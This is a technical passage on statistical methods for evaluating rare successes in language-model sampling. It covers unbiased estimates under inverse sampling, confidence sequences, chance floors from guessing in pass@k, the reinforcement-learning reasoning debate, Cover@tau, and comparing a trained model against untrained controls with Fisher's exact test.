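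Hu and colleagues use r/K in PassUntil, usually with r = 1 or 2, and prove that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable. Such an estimate can still be biased. With r = 1 and no limit on the number of samples, the average estimate would be about 2.6 times the true success rate when that rate is 10%, and 11.5 times when it is 0.001%. Because the bias is larger at lower success rates, it could make small models look better relative to large ones.

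For r of at least 2, there is an unbiased estimate:

estimate of p = (r − 1) / (K − 1)

The estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) leaves out the final sample, which is always a success because the evaluator stops at one. Since (r − 1)/(n − 1) × C(n − 1, r − 1) = C(n − 2, r − 2), multiplying P(K = n) by the estimate gives p times the probability that success number r − 1 comes at sample n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value is p and the estimate is unbiased. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) describes it as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. With r = 1, the formula gives 0/0 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise, so an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate from it should wait for a second success.

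Scholz derives the exact interval by the same argument as for a fixed number of samples:

lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(r, K − r + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(r, K − r)

The lower end matches the Clopper-Pearson lower end for r successes in K samples, but the upper end is smaller. The table shows two results under each rule.

| Result | Number of samples fixed in advance | Stopped at the last success |
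|---|---|---|
| 12 successes in 10,000: estimate | 0.120% | 0.110% |
| 12 successes in 10,000: interval | 0.062% to 0.210% | 0.062% to 0.197% |
| 1 success in 800: estimate | 0.125% | no useful unbiased estimate |
| 1 success in 800: interval | 0.003% to 0.69% | 0.003% to 0.46% |

If an evaluator stops at a set number of successes and mistakenly reports the ordinary interval, that interval will therefore still have at least 95% coverage, and the mistake will mostly harm the estimate.

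An advantage of the method is that r determines the relative precision whatever the true rate p. Mendo cites results showing that, under certain conditions and for r of at least 3, p is guaranteed to lie within chosen factors of the estimate with a chosen confidence. A fixed number of samples cannot provide this guarantee, because the number of successes may be zero.

An evaluator also needs a limit on K, or a question that the model can't answer would keep the program running forever. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) studies this combined rule of stopping at either a success or the limit. If the evaluator reaches the limit without a success, the one-sided upper bound on the success rate is the same as if the number of samples had been fixed in advance. For PassUntil's limit of 100,000, that bound is about 0.003%.

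### Intervals that hold at any stopping time

Other stopping rules can make the ordinary interval invalid. Suppose the true rate is 0.0003 and an evaluator recomputes the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after every sample, planning to stop as soon as its lower end exceeds 0.0003. At any sample size fixed in advance, the chance that the lower end exceeds the true rate is at most 2.5%. The chance that this happens within the first 10,000 samples is about 9%, and with unlimited samples it is certain to happen eventually.

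Waiting for a long run of failures has the same fault. The rule that 2,995 failures in a row exclude a success rate of 0.1% is also derived in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026). It works for the first 2,995 samples, but not for a run found anywhere in a longer record. A model with a success rate of 0.12% would have such a run somewhere in 100,000 samples about 96% of the time.

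Evaluators who want to look at the results as often as they like need a confidence sequence, which has an interval for every sample size. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for evaluators who want to stop once an estimate is accurate enough.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a hypothesized rate q. If q is the true rate and the bets are fair, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and the probability that their wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 by Ville's inequality (1939). The evaluator can so reject q when the wealth reaches 20, no matter how often they check.

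A simple strategy spreads the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After c successes in n samples, the gambler's wealth is then 1 divided by (n + 1) × C(n, c) q^c (1 − q)^(n−c), so the 95% interval contains every q for which:

C(n, c) q^c (1 − q)^(n−c) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

For 12 successes in 10,000 samples, this interval runs from 0.023% to 0.35%, compared with 0.062% to 0.21% for Clopper-Pearson. With no successes, its upper limit is 0.12%, about three times the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. A strategy that puts more of the stake on small rates can narrow these intervals, but the evaluator must choose it before seeing the results.

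Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use such bets to decide when to stop sampling a language model. Their method tests whether an answer named in advance is the most common one in the model's output. It stops when two conditions hold:

- a bet that the named answer is more common than its closest observed rival has reached a wealth of 3/ε, where ε is the permitted chance of a false result;
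- a lower bound on the named answer's probability exceeds an upper bound on the probability of every answer that has not yet appeared.

The second condition is needed because the model might have a common answer that the samples have missed so far. The upper bound on the rate of any unseen answer is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^n / u ≤ ε/3. With ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.11%. It holds for all unseen answers at once and at every sample size, so an evaluator could also use it to bound the rate of a correct answer that never appeared.

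In simulations, CITE never falsely certified an answer. On an emergency medicine test, it certified the most common answer from a Qwen3 model in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. To check the error rate on real models, Ota and colleagues deliberately named the second most common answer. The highest false certification rate among the methods they compared was 5.2%, which is consistent with the permitted 5% given the number of comparisons.

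The most common answer isn't necessarily correct, as Ota and colleagues note. CITE couldn't certify the correct answer in the running example because it makes up only about 0.12% of the samples, but CITE's lower bound on that answer's probability would still be valid. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to name the answer before sampling. Naming whichever answer is most common in the samples is a search over answers, so it needs a correction like the one for 20 prompts.

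### When samples are not independent

All of these intervals, including confidence sequences, require independent samples from an unchanged model. Software bugs can make attempts dependent even when they are meant to start separately.

A sampler's random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If an evaluator splits 10,000 samples into 100 jobs that all use the same seed, they may get the same 100 answers 100 times. One correct answer would then count as 100 successes, and finding no successes would give an upper bound on the success rate of 3%, not 0.03%. Caching has a similar effect, because some software stores the response to a prompt and returns it when the prompt appears again, without running the model. Evaluators should switch caching off, give each job its own seed and check for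 duplicates. Short answers will repeat by chance, but identical long answers at T = 1 suggest a shared seed or caching.

The provider of an online model may change the model or its hidden instructions during the test. The count then mixes results from two systems and may not describe either. Recording the time of each sample allows a rough check. If the rate is constant, each of the 12 successes is equally likely to fall in the first or second half of the samples, and a split of 11 to 1 or more uneven would happen only 0.6% of the time. Alternating samples from the trained model and the control also helps if the service treats both the same way.

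### Mistakes by the checker

Errors by the checker don't average out as the number of samples grows. With t and f again as the probabilities that it accepts a correct and a wrong answer, the share of answers that it accepts approaches:

accepted share = p × t + (1 − p) × f

When p is tiny, even a small f can account for most of the accepted share. With t = 1 and f = 0.1%, correcting for false successes would lower the estimate of p in the running example from 0.12% to 0.02%. The interval for the accepted share, 0.062% to 0.21%, includes 0.1%, so the model might have no true successes.

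Subtracting f works only if the evaluator knows it precisely. Showing that f is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 wrong answers, all of which the checker rejects. These answers should come from the model under test at the same settings, since a checker may reject most mistakes but accept a particular wrong answer that this model often gives. The control may make different mistakes, so its f may differ.

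Reading the twelve accepted answers by hand is easier. It removes false successes but doesn't find correct answers that the checker rejected. If the evaluator reads 300 of the 9,988 rejected answers and finds none correct, up to 1% of the rejected answers could still be correct. That would be about 100 missed successes, eight times as many as the checker found. A second, more lenient checker can narrow the search, for example by selecting every rejected answer that contains the key number or name for the evaluator to read.

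## What guessing alone scores after many samples

Even when the checker grades every final answer correctly, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or guessed it. A lucky guess is often too unlikely to matter in one attempt at a hard question, but it becomes likely over hundreds of attempts, so pass@k rises for a guesser just as it does for a model with a weak ability.

### How chance grows with k

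Suppose a guesser picks one of m possible answers at random, each with the same probability. Its success rate is 1/m, so:

pass@k of a uniform guesser = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.815 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.419 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
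| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.226 | 0.641 |

The first row is the usual multiple-choice format. The last row is for the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. To keep a uniform guesser's pass@k below 5%, each question needs about 20 possible answers per attempt, or about 20,000 for 1,024 attempts.

### Why the answer format doesn't fix the floor

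Real models don't guess uniformly. Suppose a model that can't solve AIME problems makes half its guesses among the numbers from 1 to 50 and the other half among the remaining 950, evenly within each group:

| Correct answer | Success rate | Pass@64 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.474 | 1.000 |
| 733 | 0.00053 | 0.033 | 0.417 |
| Any number, if the model guessed uniformly | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.641 |

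This model does better than a uniform guesser on common answers and worse on unusual ones. If all 1,000 answers were equally common in the test, its average pass@1,024 would be 0.45, below the uniform guesser's 0.64. If half the correct answers were between 1 and 50, its average would be 0.71.

The question can also narrow the range of possible answers. One AIME problem from 2024 asks how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. Only 195 own a diamond ring, one of the four items, so a guesser who notices this has 196 answers to choose from and a pass@1,024 of 0.995. In multiple-choice tests, a model that can rule out two of four options has a success rate of 0.5 by guessing between the other two. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models saw only the options, not the question, and still beat a majority baseline in 11 of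 12 cases.

The floor therefore depends on the model and the question as well as the format. If the question in the running example had a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, a uniform guesser would be right about 10 times in 10,000, and the trained model's 12 successes would look like chance. But the control was right only 3 times, so the uniform rate may be too high a floor for this question.

### Base models catch up at large k

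Guessing became part of a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to language models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared base models, which have had only general training on text, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The base models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They usually drew 128 answers per problem, but drew 1,024 on the AIME and another contest.

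With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

The curves can cross in this way if training makes a model more reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.02 on every problem, while the trained version has a rate of 0.5 on 70% of the problems and 0 on the rest. At k = 1, the trained version scores 0.35 and the base model scores 0.02. The base model scores higher from k = 60 onward and reaches 0.92 at k = 128, while the trained version can never exceed 0.70. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva. After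 training, the model had more problems with a success rate near 1, but also more that it never solved.

Uniform guessing among 50 answers would also produce a success rate of 0.02 on every problem, so crossing curves can't distinguish a weak ability from luck. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. With 1,024 attempts per problem, guessing uniformly among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would solve about 19 on average.

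The curves also don't cross in every comparison. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, and all six trained versions scored higher, from 96.4% to 97.4%. On 821 problems from the same source as the training problems, three of the six scored slightly above the base model. But longer training with one algorithm, GRPO, lowered pass@256 on these 821 problems from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

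Truncation may have widened the gap. If training concentrates probability on fewer answers, top-p sampling at 0.95 will remove more of the alternatives. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k.

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossing on a subset of MathVision, a test of math problems with images, where a trained 7-billion-parameter model was ahead of its base model only up to k = 4. MathVision includes multiple-choice questions, so guessing may have contributed unless the subset left them out.

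### Checking the rarest successes by hand

Yue and colleagues raised the problem of guessing themselves. As k grows, they noted, a model may reason wrongly and still arrive at the correct number. They therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, but at least once:

| Test | Model | Problems checked | With at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
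| School mathematics | Base | 25 | 24 |
| School mathematics | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Base | 6, plus one unclear case | 5 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Trained | 6 | 4 |
| Mathematics with images | Original | 8 | 7 |
| Mathematics with images | Trained | 8 | 7 |

To remove AIME problems that seemed easy to guess, the team had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer each problem many times without reasoning. They dropped the problems it got right occasionally but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. The pass@k curves followed a similar pattern on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems. For the mathematics problems with images, the team removed all multiple-choice questions.

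The checks are good evidence that the base model can solve most of these problems by sound reasoning. One sound solution among n samples is enough for a problem to count as solved at k = n. But the checks don't show how many of the other correct answers were lucky, so they can't correct the curve at smaller k. The AIME sample is also tiny, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 in 6 runs from 36% to 99.6%.

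It isn't always clear what counts as sound reasoning. For example, Yue and colleagues print as correct one solution to the problem about the 900 residents that contains two arithmetic errors. The model's equation is right, but it writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73. Whether a reader would accept this solution depends on whether they judge the method or check every line.

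Programming tasks are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues compared a trained code model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, using LiveCodeBench (a collection of recent programming problems) and two other problem sets. The trained model was again ahead at small k and behind at large k. Of 51 LiveCodeBench problems with listed results, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that both solved. The difference is small, but guessing can hardly explain it.

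### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct.

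To see how much this can matter, suppose a model reasons soundly with probability g. Sound reasoning leads to the correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β:

p = g × α + (1 − g) × β

With g = 0.002, α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the success rate is about 0.012, but only 15% of the correct answers come from sound reasoning. Pass@256 is 0.95 and CoT-Pass@256 is 0.37. Wen and colleagues also use these quantities to explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. When α is greater than β, sound solutions earn above-average rewards within a large enough group of samples, so training makes them more common.

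They tested Qwen2.5-32B against DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' results, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its answers. The trained model had only a slight advantage on MATH-500 and the AMC23 contest, and none on Minerva, perhaps because Minerva contains many physics problems and the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

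The paper's examples show that right answers from wrong reasoning aren't always random guesses. One AIME problem asks about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, and still got the correct answer, 480. A mistake like this could give the right answer every time the model makes it, so β for one problem can be far above 1 in 1,000. In another problem, about a tetrahedron, the model set up a calculation with wrong entries, never carried it out, and wrote the correct answer, 104. The model may have remembered it from its training data.

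Trained models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning and examined the model's solutions during training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. They also read some of the model's judgements on difficult problems and considered it fairly reliable, but they list the use of a language model as a judge as a main limitation, along with the small number of models and the restriction to mathematics.

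As the number of samples grows, a judge becomes more likely to accept at least one flawed solution. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of flawed solutions and its three checks are independent, a flawed solution passes the majority rule 2.8% of the time. A model that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 30 times would get credit for the problem 57% of the time. Requiring all three checks to accept the solution lowers this to 3%. But three checks by one model are probably not independent, because a model that misses an error once may miss it every time.

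The judge may also reject terse but valid solutions, because its instructions list missing steps as a fault. If base models write less complete solutions than trained ones, these wrong rejections would widen the gap on AIME. The printed examples don't show whether this happens, since in all of them the judge found real errors in the base model's reasoning.

Still, the stricter measure changed the result on AIME, which suggests that final answers alone overstate the base model's performance there. Yue and colleagues' checks and code results suggest that guessing does not fully explain the crossing. The two teams also used different models for their AIME checks, and a strong base model could get many hard problems right by luck while a weaker one has sound solutions to most of the few it solves. The evidence from code is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning improved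 pass@k up to k = 1,024 for a model called AceReason-Nemotron, with a lasting advantage on a later version of LiveCodeBench.

### A 2026 test with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared plain reinforcement learning with a method that also trains the model on worked solutions. For the second method, they sampled the model 256 times on each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They then trained it on worked solutions to 20 of these problems, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle twice more.

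Across five models and three mathematics tests, plain reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the method with teaching raised it by 9.8 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that plain reinforcement learning adds little at large k. The gain from teaching also fits their finding that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed above its base model throughout the pass@k curve.

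Part of the gain could still be luck, since pass@256 scores only final answers. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed 256 times, the taught version solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. Some results would change in both directions even without training, because a problem with a success rate near 1 in 256 is often solved in one set of 256 samples and missed in the next.

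Several AIME scores are lower than a uniform guesser would get. With 256 attempts, the guesser's expected score is 22.6%, but DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 10.0% on AIME 2025 before further training. A model can score this low if it repeats the same wrong answers or often fails to finish.

### Cover@tau and the weight on tiny rates

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@tau, which requires some reliability. It is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least tau (τ). In the earlier invented example, the base model has a success rate of 0.02 on every problem, so its Cover@0.01 is 100% and its Cover@0.1 is 0%. The trained version covers 70% at both thresholds.

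Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@tau over all thresholds. For one question with success rate p, calculus gives:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The integral adds up the weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) for every threshold that the question meets. Averaging over all the questions replaces "this question meets τ" with the share of questions that do:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

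At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@k is the average success rate. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 100, 63% of it is on thresholds below 0.01 and 99% is on thresholds below 0.05. In the limit, pass@k tends to the share of questions with a success rate above zero. Under plain sampling, that includes every question with an answer short enough to fit in the output, so pass@k approaches 1 even for a model that only guesses.

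*Beyond Pass@k* illustrates this with probability problems whose test set contains only 30 different answers. An untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples, but guessing uniformly among those 30 answers would reach 0.99 with 136. On a harder version of the problems, the untuned model had a much higher pass@k than the trained models at large k, but its coverage fell sharply once τ, the share of samples that must be correct for a problem to count as solved, rose to 0.025.

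The measure can also change the ranking of trained models. On a set of integration problems, the results were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| Trained with GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained with KL-Cov, which encourages more varied answers | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO solved more problems at least some of the time, while KL-Cov solved more of them reliably.

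A threshold is only useful if it exceeds the success rate of guessing. On four-option questions, a uniform guesser has a Cover@0.2 of 100%, because its success rate on each question is 0.25. Questions near the threshold can also be misclassified because of sampling error. With 100 samples, a question whose true success rate is exactly 0.2 will score below 0.2 about 46% of the time.

### What each remedy costs

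| Remedy | How it limits guessing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger answer space | Makes each random guess less likely to succeed | Someone has to write new questions or options |
| Removing multiple-choice questions | Removes the questions that are easiest to guess | The test becomes smaller and may cover different skills |
| Checking the reasoning | Rejects lucky answers with flawed reasoning | Experts need time, and automatic judges make errors |
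| Requiring repeated success | Ignores isolated lucky answers | It also ignores rare abilities |

Eltahir and colleagues enlarge the answer space by grouping several questions about the same passage, image or topic and pooling their existing options into one list. The model must match each question to its answer, using each option at most once. With five four-option questions, random guessing gets all five right once in 1,024 attempts in the ordinary format and about once in 1.9 million with pooling. Over 1,024 attempts, the chance of guessing all five correctly at least once is 63% in the ordinary format and 0.06% with pooling.

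The protection applies only to whole groups. The chance of guessing a single question correctly is still 1 in 20, which gives a pass@64 of 0.96. The method needs related questions and longer prompts, and evaluators must check that no option in the pool correctly answers more than one question. Eltahir and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks with greedy decoding, so they did not measure its effect on repeated sampling. On a reading test, the strongest model's share of fully correct groups fell from 79% to 68%.

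CircularEval, an earlier method, presents a four-option question with its options in every rotation and counts it as passed only if the model answers correctly each time. A random guesser passes with probability 1/256. The method requires four times as many model calls, and a model that always picks the same plausible option, whatever its position, will still pass whenever that option is correct.

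Requiring several correct answers works well when random guesses are rarely correct. On an AIME problem, a uniform guesser has a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 samples but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. A model with a success rate of 0.01 would get at least five about 98% of the time. But at the running example's estimated rate of 0.0012, a model would get five less than 1% of the time, so the rule would almost always miss the ability the evaluator is looking for.

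## Estimating the chance floor from an untrained control model

The remedies in the previous section change the test so that guesses succeed less often. An evaluator can also leave the test unchanged and measure how often guessing succeeds by sampling a control model that lacks the ability.

### The procedure

1. Choose a control that differs from the trained model in the training under test and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
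2. Before sampling, fix the prompt, temperature, truncation, length limit, checker and number of samples, and use the same ones for both models.
3. Draw the samples, alternating between the models if a service might change during the test.
4. Grade all the answers together, without telling the checker which model wrote them.
5. Compare the two counts with an exact test, and report an interval for the difference or the ratio.

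Matching the settings protects against anything that raises the success rates of both models. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately bad test of memorization. The researchers gave an OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages newer than that data, so the test does not measure memorization.

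Cooper and colleagues found the same fault in a serious method, which counts a sentence as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt, often meaningless, that makes the model produce it. With a modified version, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

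The control also has to get the same search for good settings as the trained model. If an evaluator tries 200 prompts on the trained model and only one on the control, the trained model has 200 chances of a lucky result. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If one guesser gets at most x questions right with probability F(x), the best of t guessers does so with probability F(x)^t. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers gets 57.5% right on average. They tested six small models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the usual guessing rate in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the best of t guessers.

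### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it shares with the trained model | What a gap between them could reflect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before the training | All earlier training | Knowledge, answer format or willingness to answer | It may rarely give an answer |
| The same network with random weights | Only the architecture | Any learning at all | It almost never gives an answer |
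| The same training with shuffled answers | Earlier training, questions, answer format and common answers | The link between each question and its answer | It may learn the wrong answers |
| Comparable items that the model never saw | Everything, since it is the same model | Training on the tested items | The items may differ in difficulty |

The obvious control is the model from before the training, and developers usually have a copy. But it must lack the ability. If its earlier training data already contained the answer, its success rate reflects knowledge as well as chance, and comparing the two models shows only what the later training added.

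This control can also set the floor too low because it hasn't learned to answer in the expected form. Suppose the trained model in the running example gives an answer of the right kind in 99% of its samples, while the control drifts off topic and gives one in only 25%. If 12 of the trained model's 9,900 answers and 3 of the control's 2,500 are correct, both models are right in 0.12% of their answers. Training would then have made the model more likely to give an answer, but no more likely to get this question right when it does. Evaluators should therefore report how many of each model's samples contain an answer of the right kind. If the two models differ a lot, worked examples in the prompt may help the control to answer.

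A network with random weights gives a much worse estimate of the chance floor. It gives all tokens roughly similar probabilities, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it produces a particular one-token answer about once in 50,000 attempts. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a model that outputs such numbers at random is right about once in 1,000 attempts. The random network would therefore put the floor about 50 times too low. It's more useful for testing the checker, because a checker that accepts random text is faulty.

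To make a shuffled control, the evaluator repeats the training after randomly reassigning the answers among the questions. The control learns to answer and learns which answers are common, but its training data no longer links questions to their correct answers. The control may also memorize the false answers. If it gives its false answer to a question 95% of the time, only 5% of its samples are guesses, so its rate on the true answer could be 20 times too low. Leaving the test questions out of the control's training avoids this.

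The last option is to keep the model and change the items. Since the same model answers both sets, its format and tendency to answer should affect both equally. But it is hard to find unseen items that are just as easy to guess.

### The floor on a single question

On a single question, the control's success rate is the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which may depend mostly on how common that answer is. Suppose the correct answer in the running example is 47. The trained model may output 47 more often than the control because it learned the fact, or because its training texts contained many 47s. In the second case, it would also output 47 more often on other questions that call for a number.

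The evaluator can check this by giving both models similar questions whose answers are not 47 and counting how often each model outputs 47. If the trained model also outputs 47 in 12 of 10,000 samples on those questions, its 12 successes on the original question are no evidence of capability.

A stronger solution is available to an evaluator who controls the training. They can invent many facts and draw each answer at random from a pool of m possibilities. The control may have favourite answers, but it has no way of telling which questions they belong to. If it gives answer a to a question with probability q(a), and each of the m answers is equally likely to be the correct one, its expected success rate is:

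(1/m) × Σ_a q(a) ≤ 1/m

The control's probabilities across all possible answers sum to at most 1, because it gives at most one answer per sample. With 1,000 possible answers, the average floor is therefore at most 0.001, however the control distributes its guesses. For the model in the previous section that makes half its guesses among the numbers from 1 to 50, the floor on a single question is 0.01 if the correct answer is in that range and about 0.0005 otherwise, but the expected floor is exactly 0.001. Over 100 questions, the average would typically be within about 0.0002 of that.

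The same argument applies to repeated attempts. Because pass@k rises more slowly as the success rate increases, uneven preferences can only lower the expected average pass@k, so a uniform guesser's pass@k is an upper limit. Since the floor is known in advance, the control can be used to check for leaks. If its success rate is clearly above 1/m, the prompt, the checker or the control's training data has probably leaked answers.

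An evaluator can't assign random answers to facts that a model already knows, but can shuffle the correct answers among the questions when scoring and count how often the model answers a question with the answer to a different one.

### Twelve correct answers against three

In the running example, the Clopper-Pearson intervals overlap slightly, at 0.062% to 0.21% for the trained model's 12 correct answers and 0.006% to 0.088% for the control's 3. This overlap doesn't justify the common conclusion that the two rates could well be the same. If both rates were 0.075%, in the middle of the overlap, the trained model would get 12 or more correct answers about 8% of the time, and the control would get 3 or fewer about 6% of the time. Both would happen together only about 0.5% of the time.

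Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. There are 15 correct answers in total. If the models had the same success rate, each of these answers would be equally likely to come from either model, because the sample sizes are equal. The split would then be almost exactly like the result of 15 fair coin tosses, and the probability of 12 or more from the trained model is:

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

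The four numbers count the ways the trained model could have produced 12, 13, 14 or 15 of the correct answers. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution for draws without replacement and also gives 0.018. That value is the one-sided p-value, which suits an evaluator who decided in advance to look only for a higher rate in the trained model. The two-sided value is 0.035.

The same idea gives an interval for the ratio of the trained model's success rate to the control's. The trained model produced 12 of the 15 correct answers, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share, π, is 51.9% to 95.7%. With equal sample sizes, the ratio is π/(1 − π), so the best estimate is 4 and the interval is about 1.1 to 22. This is fairly good evidence that the trained model succeeds more often, but how much more often is uncertain. Guessing at the control's rate could account for anywhere from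 5% to 93% of the trained model's successes.

The plug-in formula gives a pass@1,000 of 0.26 for the control and 0.70 for the trained model. Someone who sampled the control a thousand times would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of getting the answer, even though the control was never taught it.

For the difference between the rates, a common choice is the interval that the statistician Robert Newcombe proposed in 1998. It combines two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are r₁ for the trained model and r₀ for the control, with Wilson intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₀ to u₀, then:

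lower end = (r₁ − r₀) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − r₀)²)

upper end = (r₁ − r₀) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₀ − l₀)²)

The true difference is small if the trained model's rate is near the lower end of its interval or the control's rate is near the upper end, so the first formula uses the distance from each observed rate to that end of its interval. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances because the errors are independent and rarely reach their extremes together. In the running example, the observed difference is 0.09 percentage points, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.18.

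Newcombe's interval is built from Wilson intervals and shares their weakness at very small rates. When one model gives 5 correct answers and the other gives 0, the interval barely excludes a difference of zero, even though the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.0625. Fisher's test is the safer basis for claiming a difference when the counts are this small.

The comparison also rests on just fifteen successes in total. If the true rates were exactly 0.12% and 0.03%, a repeat of the whole experiment would reach one-sided significance at the 5% level only about 70% of the time.

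### A control with no correct answers

Suppose the control had given no correct answers and the trained model had given four. If the rates were equal, all four would come from the trained model with probability 1/2⁴ = 0.0625, so the result isn't significant at the one-sided 5% level. Five against none has probability 1/2⁵ = 0.031, which is significant. The requirement rises with the control's count:

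| Correct answers from the control | Fewest needed from the trained model | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.048 |

These numbers hold for any large, equal sample sizes as long as successes are rare.

If the untrained control model fails all 10,000 attempts, the chance floor could still be above zero, with an upper bound of 0.03%. An evaluator who assumed the floor was zero would have to treat a single correct answer from the trained model as proof of ability.

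The mistake is worse if the evaluator draws fewer samples from the control. Suppose the trained model gives 12 correct answers in 10,000 samples and the control gives none in 1,000. If the two models had equal success rates, each correct answer would come from the trained model with probability 10/11, because it has ten times as many samples. All 12 would come from it with probability (10/11)¹² = 0.32. This result is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than 12 correct answers against 3 with equal sample sizes, even though the control gave no correct answers.

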